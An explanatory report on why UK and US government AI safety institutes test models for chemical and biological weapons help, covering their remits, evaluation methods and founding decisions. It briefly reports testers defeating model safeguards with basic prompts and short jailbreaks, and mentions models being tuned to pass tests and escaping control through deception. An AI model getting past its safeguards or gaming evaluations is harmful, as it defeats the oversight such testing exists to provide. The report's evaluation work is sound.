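# How chemical and biological testing became a central mission of government AI safety institutes

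## The two institutes and what they test

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a small government institute that tests advanced AI models. The British one is the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name it took in the autumn of 2026. Both date from 2023 and test, among other things, whether a model could help someone make or use a chemical or biological weapon. AI companies take part by agreement, often letting the institutes' staff try a model before its public release. Each institute has changed its name more than once, so "UK institute" and "US institute" are the easiest labels to follow.

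### Names and departments

The UK institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) described it as a start-up inside government, meant to build the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. That November, during the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's government announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. The institute kept the research and testing. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capability, stayed with policy officials in its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

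In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology across Whitehall, and the way the institute has been presented publicly since then supports that. In September the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The AI minister's speech the next month, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), came from both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. But when the institute posted *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*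 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on 30 November, the web page still placed the institute within DSIT.

The US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes it as a research unit that reports directly to NIST's director, with offices in Washington and San Francisco. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The institute had no permanent leader at the time, and NIST's head was filling in. The institute gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart.

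The American institute's name has changed twice. The Commerce Department first changed it in 2025, when it also revised the institute's list of tasks, according to SSTI, a non-profit that follows technology policy. The second change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST's careers page had the new name a day later. The institute's documents since then generally use "SI" in place of "AI".

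| Date | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI Foundation Model Taskforce | |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute (announced) |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | |
| June 2025 | | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Autumn 2026 | | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

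### What the institutes can and cannot do

Neither institute licenses models or decides whether a company may release one. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), the founding paper that British ministers presented to Parliament, said the institute was not a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions and would not certify any system as safe. The AI Safety Institute (2024) called itself a "secondary check" in a later paper on its approach to evaluations. If its testers find that a model gives good advice on growing a dangerous pathogen, they can tell the developer and ministers, but they cannot block its release.

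The US institute works on the same basis. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. As of June 2026 it also had no statute of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill that month to write the office into law. The Commerce Department had renamed and redirected the office the year before, which is easy to do without a statute.

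The nearest thing to an American release gate came in the same month, when a new executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before launch (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it.

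Not everyone accepts the word "voluntary". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, while noting that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would matter to the UK institute, which depends on American companies for much of what it tests. Conner's label may fit how companies experience the scheme, but it does not describe a legal power. Outsiders cannot check how much pressure lies behind the request while the text of the arrangement stays private.

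### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. NIST uses "leading-edge" as a synonym. The group changes with every major release, so a model that counted as frontier in 2023 would not count now. The UK institute said in 2024 that it could not test every model released. It chose those it estimated were likely to have harmful capabilities, using rough indicators such as the computing power used in training and how easily people could get access to them.

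"Dual-use" describes knowledge or tools that serve both beneficial work and weapons. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Madhu Sehwag, a researcher at the data and testing company Scale AI, gave the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein. The same process can produce something useful or harmful, and the wording of the question may not show which the person wants. This is difficult for developers because a model that answers every such question may occasionally help a poisoner, but refusing them all would fail chemists and students.

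Officials have used the term "dual-use" loosely. DSIT's founding paper listed cyber-crime, human persuasion and large-scale disinformation under "dual-use capabilities", alongside biological and chemical science. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives "dual-use science" its own heading, separate from cyber misuse and persuasion.

Chem-bio testing examines whether a model could help someone make or use chemical or biological weapons, and whether its protections prevent it from giving that help. The term is easy to confuse with the broader CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) because companies and governments often discuss all four kinds of weapon together. The UK institute's 2024 plan named only chemical and biological capabilities, and the US institute's current remit gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Neither mentions nuclear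 or radiological weapons, so "CBRN risk" is broader than the stated scope of these programmes.

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it to the public. Both institutes also test models after release. The US institute's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for both kinds of testing, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Testing before release is more useful because the developer can still retrain the model or tighten its filters before anyone has used it. Timing matters most for open-weight models, because their developers publish the numerical parameters for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards.

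Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, or staff and software that monitor accounts for suspicious use. Tests of safeguards and capability can give opposite results for the same model. A model may have detailed information about toxins but refuse nearly every request for it, or answer any request but have too little information to be useful. An alarming score on a knowledge test is therefore weak evidence of public danger until someone has also tried to get past the refusals.

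### Four ways of testing a model

In its 2024 paper the UK institute named four methods of evaluation, and they still make a good map of the field.

Automated question sets are the quickest kind of test. Testers write a large batch of questions on a subject, put them to several models and score the answers. One early British set had 101 questions on microbiology. DualChem, which Scale AI built with the US institute and published in October 2026, has 600 questions on chemistry. The UK institute described such tests as "broad but shallow", good for setting a baseline and for deciding what to test in more depth.

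In red-teaming, experts in the relevant field spend time probing the model to find out how much it can do, and they try to break its safeguards. They take their starting points from the question sets.

Human uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as internet search. If 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory exercise using search alone, and 40 of another 100 complete it with a model's help, the uplift is ten percentage points. The size of the uplift depends on the comparison. FedScoop explained uplift as assistance beyond what the person already knows. By that definition, if only 10 in 100 could complete the exercise unaided, the same result would be an uplift of thirty points. Some of the disagreement over whether models are dangerous results from this choice of comparison.

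The method for uplift studies is also still being developed. On 24 November 2026 the US institute published a first public draft of guidance on them, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until February 2027. American officials also use "uplift" for harmless gains, and one of the US institute's teams runs uplift studies of ordinary productivity.

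In agent tests, testers give an agent a goal and watch how far it gets. An agent is a system that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an outside database. In a demonstration for the 2023 summit, the research group METR told an agent to steal a student volunteer's login details. The agent researched its target and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these tests have become more important.

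The four methods differ in how directly they measure what governments worry about. A question set measures what a model knows. An uplift study measures whether a person does better with the model's help, which is closer to governments' concern, but it is slower and more expensive because it needs many volunteers and a fair comparison group. The UK institute wrote in 2024 that the field had almost no established standards and that its own tests were not comprehensive. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Scale AI's Max Fenkell gave FedScoop a related reason for governments to have their own tests, saying that models "overfit" to widely circulated ones and score better on the familiar questions than their grasp of the subject warrants.

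### What "central mission" can mean

Whether chem-bio testing is a central mission of the two institutes depends on what "central" means, and there are at least four candidates.

If "central" means first in time, the British case is good, though chemical and biological testing shared first place. The UK institute's early programme, set out in 2024, had two strands of work on misuse, one on chemical and biological capabilities and the other on cyber-attacks. In the United States, Fenkell told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the first subject of its joint work with Scale AI.

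A "central mission" could mean one named in an institute's remit, and the evidence is clearest for this meaning. Chemical and biological risks appear in the US institute's official list of tasks and in the UK institute's account of the most serious risks it studies. Both list cyber risks ahead of them. The order of a list is weak evidence of priority, but it does rule out the idea that chemical and biological risks are the sole top priority.

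It is much harder to establish that chemical and biological testing is the "best resourced" part of the institutes' work. The US institute's careers page describes six teams, including Chem/Bio, but gives no headcount or budget for any of them. The UK institute lists six areas of risk in its research agenda, and dual-use science is the only one whose details it says it will not discuss. The overall budgets set an upper limit on what each institute could be spending on this testing, but they don't show what share it receives.

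The last candidate is "most consequential", meaning that the tests led a developer to strengthen its safeguards or delay a release, or led a government to change its policy. A small team could do better on this measure than a large one. Neither institute can order a change, so the evidence has to come from what developers and ministers did after the testers reported to them. The UK institute has said that it aims to publish only a selection of its results.

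## Why the British institute began with chemical and biological misuse

British officials explained the choice piecemeal, in the progress reports of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a speech by Rishi Sunak, the papers for the Bletchley summit and the institute's own accounts from 2024. Read together, these documents contain an argument with five premises:

1. A chemical or biological attack could do enormous harm.
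2. AI could plausibly help people past the obstacles that now stop them from carrying one out.
3. The state knows things about these weapons that AI companies do not.
4. Companies should not be the only judges of whether their models are dangerous.
5. The institute had people who could do the testing, or could find them.

All five premises apply to cyber-attacks as well as to chemical and biological weapons, and the institute began with both. Severity and plausibility are reasons to choose a subject. The state's knowledge and the need for independent judges are reasons for a government to do the testing, and the supply of staff determines how soon it can start.

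### How large the harm could be

The pairing of biology with cyber dates from September 2023, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave two examples in its first progress report of how more capable models could increase danger. A model that wrote software almost as well as a person might add to cyber threats, and one that became better at modelling biology might add to biological threats. The accompanying press release promised a particular focus on systems that posed significant risks to public safety and global security, as Computer Weekly reported. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) repeated both examples in its second report seven weeks later. Neither report mentioned chemical weapons, but in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) put chemical and biological weapons first in his list of dangers, ahead of terrorism, cybercrime and loss of control.

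The taskforce's reports don't estimate how likely an attack was or how many people it might kill, but the team had little need to persuade ministers that a biological attack would be grave. The government already treated biological threats as a national priority. It had launched a Biological Security Strategy in June 2023, the month Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce. The *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* describes the strategy as a framework for making the country resilient to a range of biological threats by 2030.

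A UK government paper from October 2023, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, makes the severity argument harder to apply. It drew partly on intelligence assessments and ranked digital risks such as cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images as the most likely to appear by 2025 and the highest in impact. Help with weapons was among its six most significant risks, but a government that followed this ranking alone would have started with cyber-attacks and fraud.

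The case for biology therefore depends on looking beyond 2025 or giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills a million people has an expected toll of a thousand deaths. A government might reasonably fear it more than a series of smaller crimes that together kill a thousand people, because hospitals could cope with the crimes but not the attack. Sunak reasoned this way about losing control of AI, arguing that even uncertain and unlikely risks called for action if the consequences would be serious enough. But this reasoning can justify attention to almost any disaster, so the case also depends heavily on whether the danger is plausible.

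### Whether AI could help an attacker

The UK government publicly examined the plausibility of chemical and biological misuse most fully in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit. Officials wrote that models could supply scientific knowledge and laboratory instructions tailored to the user, help design experiments and work out why they had failed, and direct laboratory robots if connected to them. They also reported that experts disagreed about the size of the risk, and called the effect of current systems on biological and chemical security "still limited". They added that it was unclear whether a model gave an attacker anything beyond what web search already offered, because studies so far had not controlled for web search.

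According to the annex on security risks, even an attacker with a very good adviser would still need components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a task and struggle to pick up from text. The annex said these barriers were already falling and that AI could speed up the fall. For terrorists, though, it said that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" (a probability of at least 95% on the scale it used) remain an impediment to sophisticated physical attacks up to 2025.

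The taskforce also tried to produce its own evidence. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, its staff gave short demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The AI Safety Institute summarised the misuse research the following February, and the findings vary considerably in strength.

In one project, specialists at the security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into separate tasks and judged how well a model performed each one. They concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, but the project could not show uplift because nobody measured how novices did without a model.

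In another project, the researchers worked with the British company Faculty AI to test a model's safeguards. They got past the safeguards immediately with basic prompting and obtained help with a dual-use task. More sophisticated jailbreaks, which are techniques for defeating a model's refusals, took a couple of hours, and people with fairly little skill could carry them out. In some cases, a harmful request did not trigger the safeguards at all.

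The findings on how much a model could help its users were mixed. In many instances, a model gave users about the same level of information as web search, though sometimes faster. In some cases a model could also coach a person or help troubleshoot a problem, which a search engine cannot do, and the researchers thought this might give users an advantage. But models were often wrong, and the researchers warned that a novice who relied on one might do worse than without it. The institute did not say which subjects the comparison covered.

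The best-known figure came from the 101 questions on microbiology. Models answered about 5% correctly in 2021 and 60% in 2023. Guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%, so the questions were probably open-ended, and luck cannot explain much of the rise. The institute did not publish scores for students or professional biologists on the same questions, or say how many of the questions were relevant to weapons. The result is good evidence that models were improving quickly at microbiology. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of attacks, because an attacker with the correct answers would still have to obtain a pathogen and keep it alive.

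The institute acknowledged these limits, writing that the demonstrations were meant to convey the state of the field to a broad audience of policymakers, academics and companies rather than to present robust research. The politicians and experts at the summit went a little further than the evidence. According to the discussion chairs' summaries, published by the UK government as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the group on misuse concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks, including designing biological or chemical weapons. A week earlier, the government's discussion paper had treated any advantage over web search as an open question.

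The danger was plausible in 2023 because AI models were getting stronger. The Frontier AI Taskforce expected a handful of companies to finish training much stronger models in the first half of 2024. Tests take time to design, so a government that waited for proof of harm would have started designing them only after the models were in use. This is a good reason to measure the risk, but a weaker reason to believe it is large. Later studies support both the concern and the doubts. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarised early results and found that AI does not yet significantly help novices with hands-on laboratory tasks but gives substantial help with computational biology. British concern has still grown, and ministers are planning to regulate the use of AI in making synthetic DNA, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists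 using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

### What the state knows that companies do not

In its founding paper for the institute, DSIT claimed that only governments could run evaluations on national security issues, because the work required "access to very sensitive knowledge". Sunak had made the same claim in his October speech.

Making a chemical or biological weapon involves many steps, most of which are easy or well documented. A model becomes dangerous when it helps with a step at which people have failed in the past. To test for that, an examiner has to know which steps those are, and a list of them would be valuable to an attacker. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute in 2024, states that detailed modelling of a risk often requires highly sensitive information about particular paths to harm and the people who might follow them. A government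 can store this information securely and use it to write test questions. An AI company might employ biologists, but it would not normally have access to intelligence reports.

Hogarth's advisory board connected the Frontier AI Taskforce to the national security community. Three of the board's seven initial members came from that field: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence and cyber agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The others were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the investor Matt Clifford, who was also helping to organise the summit, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor whom the taskforce had recruited to speak about AI in medicine.

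The taskforce did not introduce any of the seven board members as a specialist in biological or chemical weapons. GCHQ's presence fits work on cyber-attacks. For biology, the board's membership is evidence that the taskforce could reach the right parts of the state, but weaker evidence that it already had their knowledge.

Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute*, the organisation's third progress report, that the government had taken the unusual decision to publish a discussion paper that included previously classified information. Readers cannot tell which passages had been secret, and the published sections on weapons are general. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by Bengio, says that biological and chemical risk is difficult to assess "because much of the relevant research is classified" (quoted in Professional Security's *AI safety report*). This secrecy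 supports the case for government testers, but it also means that people outside government have to take the value of the secret knowledge on trust.

The word "only" in DSIT's claim is too strong, since the taskforce itself hired private organisations to help with the work. The institute also does not hold all of the British state's knowledge about weapons. In a parliamentary answer of January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister referred to the roles of other departments, including the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, and added that DSIT does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas of risk that other departments are responsible for. The institute can find out what a model can do, but it relies on other parts of government, including the defence laboratory Dstl, to judge how much that matters.

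CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* attributes the institute's close partnership with the American government to Britain's membership in the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of English-speaking countries. British testers may therefore be able to draw on allies' secrets as well as Britain's own. This is an outsider's explanation for the institute's standing today, and officials did not give it in 2023 as a reason for choosing biology.

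Officials did give the related reason that they wanted to avoid duplicating other work. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the summit to misuse and loss of control, and said that existing international and domestic processes could best deal with misinformation, bias and mass automation. The institute's *Early lessons* says staff looked for areas where government expertise added value and where they would not repeat what others were doing. On this view, few organisations could study whether a model helps people make nerve agents, whereas universities and regulators could study a biased hiring tool without a security clearance.

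### Why companies should not mark their own homework

The taskforce's first report said a neutral third party needed to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Sunak used the same metaphor in October 2023 and again in an interview for The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

One worry is about companies' incentives. *UK Department of Science, Innovation and Technology publishes papers on frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, compares the problem to carbon emissions. A company that releases a dangerous model may bear little of the resulting harm, so it has too little reason to prevent it, especially if caution would put it behind its competitors. The comparison suits biological weapons particularly well because no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

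DSIT also noted that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. This would be a problem even if the companies were honest. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) gives the same explanation from outside government, arguing that companies' own testing was inadequate and that states therefore had a pressing need for credible external evaluations.

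Both worries apply to every risk a model might pose, so they explain why a government tester exists but not which risks it chose to test. Independence still has some bearing on that choice. The institute's staff wrote in *Early lessons* that an outside evaluator has no conflict of interest when deciding which risks to look for. A company might prefer not to examine a danger that would delay a profitable release.

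The institute's independence had limits from the beginning. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the government first asked the companies for their models' weights, or numerical parameters, and the companies refused. Officials dropped the request after realising they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface. They still worried that companies might watch the tests and adjust their models to pass, so the two sides agreed that the companies would not keep logs of the government's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves.

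The access that companies were willing to give may have favoured misuse as a subject, because it suited questions about dangerous knowledge better than some other questions. A tester can ask a model for help with a chemical synthesis through a chat window and judge the reply. Studying how a model comes to have hidden aims is much harder without access to its internal workings. TIME does not link access to the choice of subject, and the taskforce had named biology and cyber before the testing arrangements were complete.

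### Finding the people

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused a doctorate to join. Hogarth measured progress by his researchers' combined years of experience in the field, which reached 50 in September, 150 at the end of October and 168 in January 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, issued before the Seoul summit of May 2024, described a technical team of more than 30 researchers.

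These totals count experience with AI. They do not show how many staff knew how to grow a bacterium or handle a toxic precursor, skills that chem-bio testing also needs. Even AI experts were hard to recruit. The second progress report described persuading leading researchers to join the government as the taskforce's hardest challenge, since companies could pay far more.

The taskforce therefore bought in much of its specialist knowledge. Its partners in September included the research organisation RAND and Trail of Bits. By 20 October it had signed contracts with Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy. IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reported that the new contracts would examine how AI could improve human capabilities in specialised fields, an effect known as uplift. By February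 2024 the network had grown to more than 20 organisations. Hogarth named FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for biology, among those helping to build the institute's tests.

That month the institute published its criterion for choosing subjects. Its initial scope covered areas "where risks are both significant and plausible", and where it had built its own capability or found a partner that had it. Its two strands of work on misuse, chem-bio and cyber, met this standard. The institute said it had set its agenda after talking to industry and academia, and that misuse in both areas could cause significant large-scale harm if left unchecked.

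### Whether the institute chose what was easy to test

One objection to the capability part of the criterion is that a severe and plausible risk could be left off the list because nobody suitable was available to study it. An institute that follows such a rule may end up working on the risks that are easiest to study rather than those that matter most. A government can hire established experts in biology, and a test with marked answers gives a percentage that a minister can understand, but there is no comparable test for whether millions of people trust chatbots too much.

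Critics could argue that a focus on deliberate misuse might miss unintended risks. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI* describes research by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The centre consulted more than 50 experts and found that threats to national security came from people who set out to do harm, but also from improper use and experimentation, from trusting AI's outputs too much, and from taking excessive risks for fear of missing out on the technology.

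The best reply is that the institute seems to have picked its subjects first and then looked for people to work on them. The taskforce named biology as one of its two examples on 7 September 2023, in a report that did not describe any of its first partners as biosecurity specialists. The contract with Gryphon Scientific became public the following month. Likewise, the institute listed cyber-attacks as a priority in February 2024, while it was still advertising for someone to lead its cyber team. Talks with Gryphon may have begun before September, so this evidence is persuasive but not conclusive.

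The institute also presented the shortage of expertise as temporary. It wrote in February 2024 that it was surveying risks outside its initial agenda and would in time build the capacity to work on them. By then it had already run a study of social bias in models. The later criteria in the AI Security Institute's research agenda no longer include a condition about staff. They include the potential for severe and widespread harm or threats to national security, how much the most advanced AI makes a risk worse, and whether a government-backed organisation is best placed to deliver the solutions. Chemical and biological risks remain among the institute's priorities under these criteria. They would have been more likely to lose their place as the institute grew if it had chosen them mainly for convenience.

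Biology is hard to test beyond basic knowledge, so the institute is unlikely to have chosen it for convenience. Any team with a subject expert can write introductory questions, but finding out whether a model would help a real attacker is far harder, because the most direct experiment would itself be dangerous. *Early lessons* explains that testers have to use harmless stand-in tasks and then establish, with experts, that success at those tasks is evidence about the dangerous ones. The institute also said it could not run human uplift studies for every subject.

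A weaker version of the objection is still plausible. Early choices tend to last, because an institute that has built question sets, signed contracts and obtained clearances in one field can do further work there more easily than in other fields. The February 2024 criterion could therefore have influenced the institute's priorities long after the original staff shortage had eased. Nobody can measure that effect from the published documents, since they do not show which proposals the institute turned down for lack of staff.

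### Explanations from outside the institute

Journalists have since described a larger role for the heads of AI companies. In May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. Two people familiar with the meeting told TIME that after a polite conversation about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his guests by asking about the risks and why they had signed a declaration that put the danger from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also got each of them to agree to give the government access to models before release.

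Sunak has been open about this influence. In his October 2023 speech he gave the developers' warnings as a reason for leaders to act. In 2026 he told The New York Times that the three had described AI's abilities as accelerating, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security, and that the pace had surprised even them. The company leaders clearly helped to persuade him that AI was dangerous enough to need a government testing body. It is much less certain that they also steered that body towards chemical and biological weapons, because neither account mentions them raising the subject at the meeting.

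Hogarth's background raises a similar question, because he had been an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the taskforce would test. The New York Times reports that he sold the stake after taking the job, to avoid a conflict of interest, and that the sale cost him a great deal as the company's value rose. Selling would not have changed whatever views about AI risk had led him to invest, but such views are hardly improper in someone hired to run a body that studies those risks.

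Another explanation is that people who already worried about pandemics brought the subject with them. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and none of it shows who proposed biology or when. The Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that published the declaration about pandemics and nuclear war, was one of the taskforce's first partners. But the declaration compared the seriousness of AI with that of a pandemic, and did not predict that AI would cause one. According to TIME, the government had modelled the taskforce on its Covid-19 vaccine unit. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had also run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. However, the taskforce's first report cited this work, along with his part in the Brexit negotiations, as evidence that he could build good teams quickly in government.

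A less personal explanation is that misuse looked more concrete than the alternatives. TIME's 2024 profile *Jade Leung* described tests for cyber, biological and chemical attacks as the key responsibility of the institute's chief technology officer, and tests for whether AI could escape its designers' control as "more speculative". Officials saw a similar difference. The discussion paper for the summit reported that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely. Terrorists and chemical weapons, by contrast, already existed, and departments across Whitehall employed people to think about them. In *Our First Year*, published in November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute particularly focused on the gravest risks, which they called "the sober responsibility of governments". Ministers who were new to AI could accept responsibility for preventing a chemical attack without first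 taking a side on superintelligence.

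## How the American institute was assigned the same subject

British officials had to make a case for testing whether AI could help people build chemical and biological weapons, but the executive order that led to the American institute already included the subject. President Joe Biden signed that order in October 2023, and a year later he set out the institute's duties in a National Security Memorandum, a directive that tells federal agencies how to handle a security problem. In the meantime, the institute's staff signed agreements with AI companies, drafted guidance and asked scientists for advice. They could set some of their own priorities, but had less freedom to do so than the British.

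### Broad aims and a specific definition

When the Commerce Department announced the institute's first strategy, it wrote that NIST had established the institute "at the direction of President Biden". The institute's stated aims were general. Its strategy rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science, and neither was specific to a particular danger.

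Biden's order was more specific, because it defined the models that concerned the government. A foundation model is a large model, trained on a broad range of data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Under the order it counted as "dual-use" if it performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces the order's three examples:

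- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyber-attacks by automating the search for weaknesses in software;
- escaping human control through deception.

The weapons example describes uplift for novices specifically. The order also required the Commerce Department to write guidelines for developers who red-team these models. An institute that existed to carry out the order could hardly have ignored weapons. But the definition treated all four kinds of weapon alike, so it gave the institute no reason to test for chemical and biological dangers but not nuclear ones.

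### Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

The institute needed access to companies' models to test them before release. On 29 August 2024, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind between the American government and the AI industry. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

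The agreements were memoranda of understanding with no legal force (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST also tied the evaluations to Biden's executive order and to voluntary promises developers had made to his administration, so the arrangement depended partly on a president with five months left in office.

NIST's announcement referred to "a range of risk areas" and did not name chemical or biological weapons. The agreements gave the institute models to test, but they are poor evidence of which risks it most wanted to test for.

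### A request for advice on biological design tools

On 4 October 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute published *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, a request for information (a formal notice inviting outsiders to advise a government agency). The institute accepted replies until 3 December and said they might inform its overall approach to biosecurity evaluations.

The request concerned specialised "chem-bio AI models", which help scientists analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. Examples included tools for designing proteins or the modified viruses that carry genes into cells, and automated platforms for running experiments. Unlike a chatbot, which might explain a laboratory method, one of these tools might design a molecule. The institute noted that the tools could speed up drug discovery and the development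 of defences against disease, but warned that people might misuse them to design more virulent pathogens, or biological agents that could evade existing security measures.

One such measure is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA can check a customer's order for dangerous sequences, and the institute asked how chem-bio models might strengthen or weaken these checks. It also asked:

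- whether question sets and red-teaming, which testers had developed for general models, would work on specialised ones;
- how to evaluate a tool with a legitimate purpose that might still produce a harmful design;
- which sets of biological or chemical data would be most dangerous if someone used them to train a model further;
- what could happen if a language model operated a specialised tool, or if several models ran an automated laboratory without a person's involvement.

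The notice is the strongest evidence that the institute had its own interest in biology. It went beyond the executive order's definition, which covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, while many specialised tools are much smaller. The notice also included a dedicated email address for biological matters, so the institute had probably begun to organise work on the subject before Biden formally assigned it.

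The assignment came only 20 days later, though, and it was no surprise. Biden's 2023 order had required a national security memorandum on AI. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, reports that a National Security Council official publicly described the planned document in June 2024. The institute's staff may have known roughly what was coming when they issued their request. They may also have helped shape the memorandum, since presidents' aides usually consult the agencies that will carry out such directives. The timing therefore doesn't show who had the idea first.

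### The memorandum's orders

Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI* on 24 October 2024. A senior official in his administration called it a "formal charter" for the institute, CSIS reported. Section 3.3, which covers the management of risks from AI, sets out the institute's duties.

The section made the institute the government's main point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing before and after release. Commerce had to build a lasting capacity to lead unclassified pre-deployment testing for risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, autonomous action by AI systems, and other risks "as appropriate", with nuclear risk the only explicit exception. Testing could also address threats to civil rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, where officials considered it appropriate.

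Biden also set deadlines, counted in days from 24 October. Those that matter most for weapons testing work out as follows.

| Task | Responsible body | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Seek to develop rapid testing for nuclear and radiological risks | Department of Energy | 120 days: 21 February 2025 |
| Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | US institute | 180 days: 22 April 2025 |
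| Issue guidance on testing and managing the risks of dual-use models | US institute | 180 days: 22 April 2025 |
| Plan future classified chem-bio evaluations | Energy, Homeland Security and the US institute | 210 days: 22 May 2025 |
| Send the president a first report on safety assessments | US institute | 270 days: 21 July 2025 |
| Set up a pilot project able to run classified chem-bio tests | Department of Energy | 270 days: 21 July 2025 |

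The institute's tests of two models had to assess whether each could aid cyber-attacks, speed up the development of chemical or biological weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the creation of other models that could do these things. The institute could also test for other risks. It had to report its findings to the developer, other agencies and the president's national security adviser, along with any measures that should be in place before release.

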